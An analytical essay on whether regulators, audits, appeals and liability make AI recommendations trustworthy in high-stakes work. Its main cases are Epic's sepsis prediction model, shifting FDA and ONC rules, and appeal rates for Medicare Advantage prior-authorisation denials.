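# Law, audit and appeal as conditions for trusting AI recommendations in high-stakes work

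## What institutions add to an automated recommendation

An automated recommendation is the output of a computer system that advises a person who formally makes the decision. Hospitals, courts and factories use such systems. A physician sees an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A judge sees a score for the chance that a defendant will be arrested again after release. A plant manager sees a suggested change to the temperature of a reactor. If no human takes a meaningful part, the result is an automated decision. The difference can be small when a person approves every recommendation without reading it. Much of this software is artificial intelligence (AI) in the sense of machine learning, which means that a program derived its rules from past records instead of a person writing them by hand.

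The physician, the judge and the manager cannot fully check the advice they receive. The physician has never seen the records behind the alert, the judge may have no access to a private company's formula, and the manager may have only minutes. They can compare the advice with their own judgement, but if that were a sufficient check, they would hardly need the advice. So they rely on the people who tested the software, those who can inspect it and those who must act when it is wrong.

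For this reason, some scholars treat trust in AI as a question about institutions, meaning regulators, courts, auditors and professional bodies, and the rules they apply. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and ethics, describes a shift towards this view from treating trustworthiness as a property of a single system. The strong form of this view is that people can trust AI in high-stakes work only where these institutions do their jobs. That depends on institutional quality, meaning how competently, impartially and predictably public bodies and courts make and apply rules. It also depends on the rule of law, under which public rules bind everyone, including the state, and independent courts can enforce them.

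### Reliability, auditability and contestability

Reliability is how often a system is right in the place, and on the people, where its deployer uses it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, not the company that built it. Developers usually measure accuracy on their own data, and patients or reactors elsewhere may differ. External validation tests the system on data from another setting to check whether it is as accurate there. Regulators contribute to reliability by requiring this evidence before a system is sold, and researchers contribute by running validation studies.

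A system is auditable if someone independent can examine how developers built it, how it performs and what it did in a given case. This requires records and auditors with a right of access to them and to the system. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations to the United States government, proposes as a minimum that the same inputs must still produce the same outputs at the time of a challenge. An agency that changed its model in June and kept no copy of the old one cannot show how it reached a decision in March.

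Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person or a professional to challenge an output and have it changed. That person needs to know that a system played a part, needs reasons specific enough to answer, and needs a reviewer who can change the result. Duties to give reasons, appeal bodies and courts provide these, and liability (the legal duty to pay for harm) gives the deployer a motive to take complaints seriously. European data protection law includes a right to contest certain automated decisions, as *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes.

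Law, audit and appeal cannot replace one another, because systems go wrong in different ways. Landau and colleagues note that the training data may be biased, the program may misstate the law, an individual's file may contain a mistake, or an official may misread a sound recommendation. A statistical tool will also produce some errors even when everyone does their job correctly. A validation study can expose biased training data, but it will miss a misreading of the statute if the test cases contain the same misreading, so a court has to address that. Often only the person concerned can notice a mistake in their own file.

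### The principal-agent argument

The physician faces what economists and political scientists call a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a car owner, hands a task to an agent, such as a mechanic, who knows more about it, so the principal has trouble telling good work from bad. *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust* (Dowding and Taylor, 2024) applies this description to a human user and an algorithm. Complete monitoring would defeat the purpose of delegating, since a principal who could follow every step might as well do the job. Drawing on work by Jenna Burrell, the paper identifies three sources of the knowledge gap with software. The company may keep the workings secret, the user may lack the training to understand them, and in large models the calculations may be too many and too strange for anyone to interpret, including the engineers.

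Institutions can deal with secrecy by giving an auditor privileged access to the code and data, and with users' lack of training by letting experts judge on their behalf, as happens with aircraft. Neither remedy helps when the experts don't understand the system either. Dowding and Taylor answer that users need a system to be evaluated but can often do without understanding it. An auditor can evaluate it by varying the inputs at random and observing the outputs. They model this on an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent American employers fictional résumés that were identical except for the names. Without needing to know how employers reasoned, the experimenters found that employers were 50% more likely to invite applicants with stereotypically white-sounding names.

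Trust depends more on the conditions surrounding a transaction than on the two parties to it. A customer who hands money to an unknown barista relies on food safety standards, fair trading law and competition between cafés. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) similarly argues that confidence in a physician is partly confidence in the hospital and the profession, and that the law supports both.

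The argument has a gap when applied to hospitals and courts, because Dowding and Taylor consider only harm to users who had some say in adopting the algorithm. They expect those users to pay for good information much as investors pay for financial advice. But a wrong risk score harms the defendant, who did not choose the software and cannot switch to another. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, consider people in this position, who are subject to AI without being its users. They argue that the public lacks the expertise and opportunity to assess each system, but can judge whether a regulatory system visibly works, with rules, documents open to external audit and penalties for breaches. The market may therefore protect the physician's interest in good advice, but protecting the interests of patients and defendants requires public law.

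DeBardeleben distinguishes accountability from liability. Accountability applies to a person, such as a physician who knows at the bedside that she may lose the right to practise if she makes a reckless choice. Liability falls on the deployer or the vendor, and it affects the software only through choices the organisation made beforehand about testing, access and records. DeBardeleben is writing about AI agents that act on their own, whereas a recommendation still passes through a professional who could lose her licence. That gives some protection, but she did not produce the advice and may be blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

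### Contestability in the professions

Transparency and explanation are commonly proposed as ways to keep such a professional in charge. Transparency means access to a system's code, data or decision rules, and explanation means an account of why it produced a given output. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan find both insufficient for expert work. For example, if a model uses 500 features to sort patients into low, medium and high risk of breast cancer, a list of all 500 would give the physician no usable reason for a result. The few features that matter may also differ between patients and change over time. Researchers have also tried showing users confidence scores or lists of important inputs, but there is no conclusive evidence that this improves decisions.

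*Shaping Our Tools* (2020) proposes letting professionals challenge a prediction while they use the system. Under an approach built on explanation, they would have to make a separate complaint afterwards. A physician could trace a risk score back to its inputs, see how changing an input changes the score, and record a disagreement that the developers then use to correct the model. Professionals would also set the thresholds for action instead of accepting the vendor's defaults. American law already gives weight to this kind of review. Congress directed the Food and Drug Administration not to regulate certain advisory software as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so the clinician's review takes the place of the agency's approval.

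The chapter is more convincing on the limits of explanation than on the benefits of its alternative, contestable design. It calls contestable design a research agenda and gives no measured results from a hospital or a court. Evidence from elsewhere is also scarce. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* says that observing how people contest systems already in use is a blind spot in the literature.

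Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, is a further obstacle. The habit could form because people check advice less carefully after it has been right for weeks, and because in many workplaces they must justify departing from the advice but not following it. A rule that a human must make the final decision does not by itself change either condition, and where a clinician's review is the main safeguard, the rule gives no protection once the clinician has stopped reviewing.

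Professionals who depart from a recommendation, or override it, sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Dowding and Taylor cite a study by Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) in which machine learning detected deceptive statements better than people did, and accuracy fell when people could overrule it. They also cite Hekler and colleagues (2019), who found that dermatologists and software together classified images of suspected skin cancer more accurately than either alone. Even a low rate of mistaken overrides can cancel the benefit of review. If 5,000 of 100,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 2,000 of them (40%) but also overturns 2,000 of the 95,000 right ones (about 2%) leaves the number of errors unchanged.

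### How many errors appeals correct

Errors that survive the professional's review become wrong decisions, and after that only a challenge can put them right. Two quantities describe how well this works. The contest rate is the share of decisions, or of wrong decisions, that anyone challenges. The reversal rate is the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change. For a body of decisions,

errors left standing = N × e × (1 − c × r)

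where N is the number of decisions, e the error rate, c the share of wrong decisions that someone contests, and r the share of those that reviewers correct. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5% wrong, people contest 10% of the wrong ones, and reviewers correct 80% of what they see. There are 5,000 errors. People contest 500 of them, reviewers correct 400, and 4,600 remain. An appeal body could truthfully report that it put right four out of five of the errors brought to it while 92% of all errors stood.

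| Change to the example | Wrong decisions | Corrected | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 10%, r = 80%) | 5,000 | 400 | 4,600 |
| Reviewers correct every contested error (r = 100%) | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Twice as many people contest (c = 20%) | 5,000 | 800 | 4,200 |
| The error rate halves (e = 2.5%) | 2,500 | 200 | 2,300 |

Doubling the contest rate removes four times as many further errors as perfecting the reviewers does, because r is already near its ceiling and c is not. But raising c is hard. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, which draws on public services in the United States and India, found that contesting was burdensome and that applicants might not succeed without support. Landau and colleagues mention confusing paperwork, time away from work and the shortage of free legal help. It is sometimes easier to hear from people before the decision. In one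 of the Harvard paper's American cases, applicants could explain their circumstances before officials refused them because of a criminal record. A procedure like that lowers e without anyone having to appeal.

Reversals matter most when they lead the agency to repair the system. Suppose that half of the 5,000 errors come from one fault, such as a program that attaches other people's earnings to claimants' files. Correcting 400 cases helps 400 people, but the next 100,000 decisions will again contain 5,000 errors. If somebody traces a few reversals to the fault and the agency fixes it, the next batch will contain 2,500 errors, of which 2,300 will stand if c and r stay the same. To do as well through appeals alone, people would have to contest more than two thirds of all wrong decisions. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to watch the volume and nature of challenges for signs of a flawed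 system. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* that individual grievances may leave a systemic harm untouched unless someone aggregates them. An appeal body cannot do this if it settles each case separately and reports to nobody.

The formula counts all errors as equally serious and leaves out cases where reviewers change a right decision into a wrong one. It also understates the problem of errors that nobody notices. A patient whose alert never sounded has nothing to appeal against, so c is close to zero, and only testing or an audit will find the error.

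### Rules on paper and trust in practice

A legislature can create rights of appeal and duties of audit without changing any number in the table. Their effect depends on enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, money, skills and legal powers that a regulator has to enforce them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring and promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and notify candidates, with civil penalties for violations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and found it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the faults. The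 city also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

New York is rich and has working courts, so strong institutions in general evidently do not guarantee a capable regulator for a particular kind of software. In countries with fewer resources, the worry is more basic. Respondents in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (2026), a study of Nigeria, wanted clear, enforceable law and judges and policymakers who understand what AI can do. Their answers show what they think trust requires but do not measure whether such reforms produce it.

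Even where trust does follow, it may be misplaced. Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person or system being judged. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, points out that polls measure only the attitude. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents distrusted a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. The practical aim is to match trust to trustworthiness, which *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) calls calibrated trust. Audit can help by penalising bad conduct and giving outsiders usable evidence, but O'Neill doubts that it reliably does either. Targets can distort the work they measure, and reports can be unreadable to the people who need them. She observes that Britain and other countries spent two or three decades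 strengthening accountability while polls generally showed public trust declining. That trend is a reason not to use public trust as the measure of whether institutions work, though it does not establish that audit failed to improve conduct.

### Two rival views

Some people would say that measured accuracy is enough to justify using a system that makes fewer mistakes than the physician or judge would make alone, and that requiring reasons and appeals adds cost and delay. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) formalises a related view. In its model, an organisation assigns each task to whichever agent, human or AI, has the lowest risk-adjusted cost, and institutions matter only so far as they affect that cost. The arithmetic above partly supports this view, since halving the error rate did far more good than doubling the contest rate. So does the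 finding on deception, where human intervention made things worse. Still, someone with no stake in the answer has to measure accuracy on the right people, and measure it again when the population or the software changes. The view therefore presupposes regulators and validation studies. Its disagreement with the institutional argument is over appeals and courts, and its supporters still have to explain what should happen to the people in the remaining 5%.

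On the other rival view, AI can stand in for weak institutions. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) distinguishes two reasons people might welcome AI. They may trust their institutions to govern it well (the "stewardship" pathway), or they may distrust those institutions and see a machine as a cleaner alternative (the "substitution" pathway). The evidence for substitution comes from one domain, online content moderation, where Molina and Sundar (2024) showed that distrust of humans can raise trust in AI. The survey that Flanders and Nungsari analyse did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace any particular institution, so it cannot show which pathway is at work.

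The idea that AI can substitute for institutions is more interesting as a claim about results than about attitudes. A clinic with no specialist, or a claimant facing an official who takes bribes, should compare the software with what is available, and an imperfect system may easily be better. The objection is that the same weak institutions will choose the software, supply its data and decide whether to act on complaints. If institutions are a precondition, the benefits of AI advice should shrink or vanish where institutions are weak, whereas if AI can substitute for them, the benefits should be largest there.

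## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals put it to use, and several independent tests then found that it performed poorly, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. These results are awkward for the view that institutions make automated recommendations trustworthy, because the United States has an experienced medical regulator, independent courts and strict licensing of physicians.

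Hospitals had good reason to want such a tool, because sepsis is a leading cause of death among inpatients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. International treatment guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis. According to Wong and colleagues, that recommendation led to broad adoption of automated tools, which health systems commonly switch on without testing them on their own patients. The guidelines therefore helped spread the software before anyone outside the company had shown that it worked.

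### How the model produces an alert

The original version is a logistic regression. It takes facts from the patient's record (x₁, x₂ and so on), multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The developers used a "penalised" form of the method, which shrinks the weights so that the formula does not fit chance patterns in the training data. Every 15 minutes the software calculates a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward. The hospital chooses a threshold, and staff receive an alert when a score passes it. A lower threshold catches more septic patients but also produces more false alarms.

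One input was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics. A physician who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. A score that rises afterwards will look accurate when researchers compare it with the final diagnosis, but the physician learns nothing new from it. Wong and colleagues list this among the likely reasons the model did worse in independent tests than in Epic's own.

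### The Michigan test of 2021

The best known of those tests, with the same lead author, is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The researchers examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, about 7% of which involved sepsis. They compared the scores the model had produced before the onset of sepsis with what later happened to each patient.

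The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model's sensitivity, the share of septic patients it flagged, was 33%. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Even if staff had responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model did flag 183 septic patients, or 7% of all cases, to whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, which is a fair measure of what it could have added to ordinary care.

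Michigan's result might have been unusual, so *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients in total. It found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own tests at three sites. Real differences between hospitals, rather than chance, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model was about as good as Epic had reported in some hospitals and worse than guessing in at least one. A hospital could find out how well the model worked on its own patients only by testing it. In a national survey that Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025, 61% of the hospitals that used predictive models had checked their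 accuracy on local data.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It replaces the single formula with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it first. It outperformed the original on every measure at every site.

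| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Most alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth, 1,850 of 103,818 visits involved sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of them finds about 1,110, but it also flags 4% of the other 101,968 visits, or roughly 4,100 false alarms. About four out of five warnings are wrong, even at the site where the model discriminates best. The hospital can suppress repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

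The thresholds also show why a hospital cannot copy another's settings. If Michigan and Emory each used the threshold in the table, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

The last row of the table covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from that first hour, which are unreliable without the blood count, and left these patients out. Counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. That figure may overstate the harm, because physicians had evidently noticed these patients. The study's definition of sepsis requires that someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so it also leaves out septic patients whom nobody treated. The definition could also make the model look more accurate than it is, because an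 alert may prompt the orders that later count as proof of sepsis.

The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. It appeared more than three years after the new version's release, and its authors knew of no earlier validation of that version across several outside health systems. They cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source for the company's own accuracy figures. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still running the original. University researchers had found the faults and the vendor had answered their criticisms, so one kind of outside check did work. But nobody had a duty to carry out that check before the model reached patients, and hospitals did not have to act on the result.

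### Why federal law left the gap

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, and software can be a device. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted advisory software that clinicians can review for themselves by removing it from the definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. To qualify, a product must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. It must use medical information about a patient or from general sources such as guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision about care. One of its purposes must also be to let clinicians conduct their own review, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*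 (2026) gives the wording.

This last criterion concerns the software's intended purpose, so a company can satisfy it by supplying enough information for a review, whether or not physicians carry one out. A real review of the Epic model would be hard. At Michigan, its second version produced a median of 93 scores per patient, each from a long series of decision trees. A physician can make her own diagnosis by checking whether the patient looks septic, but that doesn't show her how the software reached its answer.

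The FDA did not issue final guidance on the four criteria until 2022, four years after Epic had released the model without FDA review. The guidance was strict. Its examples of devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm, partly because people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias. But FDA guidance does not bind companies, and hospitals went on using the model. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute.

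In January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance. Under the earlier version, software that gave a physician one recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency will now ease enforcement for some such products, according to The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The commissioner's stated aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not seek public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The requirement of independent review is in the statute, so the FDA cannot repeal it through guidance and can only decide how strictly to interpret it and against whom to enforce it.

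### The duty to disclose

Another agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, tried to fill part of the gap. It certifies electronic health records, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, a vendor whose certified product offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 facts about it. These covered who built and paid for the tool, the data behind it, its intended patients, its known risks, how the vendor had validated it and how well it performed. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The requirement set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could comply by disclosing a poor result.

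The duty ends on 28 December 2026, when a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5 takes effect (GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the date). ONC first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and eventually removed 14, but it still removed the disclosure requirement. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that vendors also lose the duty to manage the risks of these tools, which included watching for "drift", a decline in accuracy as patients or practices change.

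ONC justified removing the disclosure requirement on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some commenters replied that the main readers had always been the hospital committees that buy software and monitor its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good reply, because a committee could have compared the vendor's figures with local results, and it will now get those figures only if it negotiates for them in the contract. The FDA's device review also doesn't cover many of these tools. Nonalgorithmic observes that only the discrimination rule remains for those, and that a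 model that is equally inaccurate for everyone could comply with it.

The disclosure duty lasted less than two years, too short to show whether it improved care. It did not end the use of the original sepsis model, which more than 100 organisations were still running eight months after the duty began. Without the duty, hospitals with money and expertise can still test models themselves. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those belonging to larger systems, were more likely to run such tests, so the loss of the duty will probably matter most to small independent hospitals.

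### Recalls of AI devices

FDA review might not have caught the problem either. Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not require a trial on patients. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's database of recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them in 182 events, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of those with it (95% confidence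 interval 1.6 to 4.7).

A later study found a weaker link. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43. Devices with no information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of the others, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no effect or a large one.

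Recalls are an imperfect measure of failure because somebody has to notice the fault and report it. In the study by Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors press such companies to launch early. Their products may also be in more hospitals, where more people can find faults. Both studies would also miss any testing that a company did but left out of the public summary. The evidence makes it plausible that testing before sale prevents failures, but does not show how many. Neither study could detect a fault in the Epic model, because both cover only products that the FDA has authorised.

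### Who pays for wrong advice

If regulators do not require tests, the threat of a lawsuit might still make physicians careful. Under American malpractice law, an injured patient must show that the physician fell below the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done, and that this caused the injury. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what follows when software recommends either standard or unusual treatment. The patient comes to harm in four situations:

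| The software recommends | The advice is | The physician | Likely result for the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | right | rejects it | liable |
| Standard care | wrong | follows it | not liable |
| Unusual care | right | rejects it | not liable |
| Unusual care | wrong | follows it | liable |

A physician is therefore safest from liability when she does what her colleagues would do, whatever the software recommends. Where she is not liable, the patient bears the loss unless the hospital or the vendor has to pay. The rule protects patients from physicians who recklessly follow unusual advice. It also gives physicians little reason to use software to spot patients for whom standard care is wrong, which might be what it does best.

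Juries may not apply the law strictly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a written case in which a physician chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. They varied whether the AI software had recommended the standard dose and whether the physician had accepted its advice. Participants judged a physician who gave standard care more favourably if the software had also recommended it. Rejecting a recommendation for standard care increased the physician's risk of liability, but rejecting one for unusual care brought no comparable protection.

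Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) studied missed diagnoses, which are closer to the sepsis case. In their *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. The share rose to 73% when software had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. It was 50% when the software had also missed the bleed, which was not a statistically significant drop from 56%. The lung cancer case showed the same pattern. When participants were also told how often the software raised false alarms, the share siding with the patient after the radiologist had disagreed with the software fell from 73% to about 49% in the brain-bleed case. The information made less difference in the cancer case.

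These results give a physician a motive to defer to a sepsis alert. If she dismisses it and the patient has sepsis, the record will show that she was warned. If she orders tests and antibiotics for a patient who turns out to be well, a lawsuit is unlikely. Yet at Michigan's 60% threshold, about seven of every eight flagged patients did not have sepsis, and unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. The lack of a warning from the software did little to excuse the radiologist, so liability would still encourage a physician to look for sepsis herself when no alert sounds.

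That is an inference from jurors' responses, since neither experiment observed physicians at work. The participants also read short cases alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Still, the effect of the false-alarm figures suggests that a physician can defend an override better if her hospital has measured how often its alerts are wrong. This gives the hospital a legal reason to validate its alerts locally, which no regulator demanded.

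The hospital can also be liable for its employees' negligence and for carelessness in choosing or maintaining software. After the Michigan study, it would struggle to argue that it could not have known about the sepsis model's faults. It is less clear how courts will treat such claims. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) found so few decisions about AI that they drew mainly on cases about older software. Vendors are harder to hold liable because their contracts often shift liability to the hospital, and because American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, as European Union legislation now does.

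## Insurance denials in Medicare Advantage and the few who appeal

Although a physician can dismiss a sepsis alert, she cannot overrule an insurer that stops paying for her patient's care. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, traditionally pays for care directly. Under Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers to provide the same benefits, mostly through a fixed monthly sum per member, so insurers generally gain when members use less care. More than half of Medicare beneficiaries are now in these plans.

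Insurers limit spending through prior authorisation, which requires a provider to get the insurer's approval before giving certain kinds of care. The health policy organisation KFF reports that 99% of Medicare Advantage members need it for at least some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) also reports that traditional Medicare saved about $650 million over four years by requiring authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips. However, an insurer may also refuse or delay care that a patient needs.

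### From a predicted stay to a last day of cover

Many patients leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation while they recover. UnitedHealth Group, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, has used the company naviHealth to manage these stays since July 2019, and one of its subsidiaries bought the company in 2020. The company's nH Predict software uses the records of similar past patients to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much function she will regain and where she will go afterwards.

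UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes what happens next. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the case. By that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, a physician who works for naviHealth. Only a medical director can refuse further coverage. If one does, the patient receives a notice that her coverage is ending. Even if her own physician believes she needs two more weeks, the insurer will not pay for them unless somebody appeals and wins.

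Suppose nH Predict estimates a 16-day stay in a skilled nursing facility for a woman recovering from a broken hip, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 14. The legal test is whether she still needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only such a facility can provide, and the estimate cannot show that. If 16 days is the median for similar patients, half of them stayed longer, and some of the others may have left only because their insurer stopped paying. But the estimate can affect the outcome even if the medical director never sees it, because an earlier review lets the insurer end coverage sooner.

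UnitedHealth replies that naviHealth does not use nH Predict to deny care. It says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool, and coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set review dates. It adds that an early estimate helps families arrange home care and equipment before discharge. That is a real benefit, and it does not require linking the estimate to payment.

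### How many denials stand

According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. That makes roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, leaving 3.7 million denials in place.

The figures for 2025 are less complete because insurers had to publish percentages but not the underlying counts. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests on average and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. UnitedHealth denied 17%. Insurers did not have to disclose how many denials people appealed, so 2024 is the latest year with the data needed for the formula for errors left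 standing, N × e × (1 − c × r).

Here N is 4.1 million denials, but nobody has measured e, the share that were wrong. The share of wrong denials that were appealed, c, may not be 11.5%, because that figure is the appeal rate for all denials. The table assumes that every reversal corrected an error and that insurers were right whenever they upheld a denial, so r, the share of appealed errors that were reversed, is 100%. The number of errors left is then the number of wrong denials among the 3.63 million that were not appealed.

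| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All wrong denials | Share of wrong denials appealed (c) | Errors left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 million | 100% | 0 |
| 20% | 1.11 million | 34% | 0.73 million |
| 40% | 1.83 million | 21% | 1.45 million |
| 80.7% | 3.31 million | 11.5% | 2.93 million |

The last row assumes that denials nobody appealed would be reversed at the same rate as those that were appealed. This is probably too pessimistic, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Some denials are also reversed because the provider later supplies a missing document, so the first reviewer may have decided correctly on the file available. An insurer may also reverse a denial for reasons other than the merits of the case. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that an insurer that upholds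 its denial faces an independent review, and that losing there lowers the plan's star rating, which is Medicare's quality grade.

Reversal rates also vary too much to be a measure of error. In traditional Medicare, where authorisation covers a different and much smaller set of services, only 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022. For admission to inpatient rehabilitation, reversal rates ranged from 14% at one Medicare Advantage insurer to 86% at another, according to *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

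Still, the top row of the table is hard to believe. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers still reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials. If patients had at first appealed only the few clear mistakes, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have dropped sharply. A change in the mix of services could have hidden such a drop, but it seems more likely that many denials nobody appealed were wrong too.

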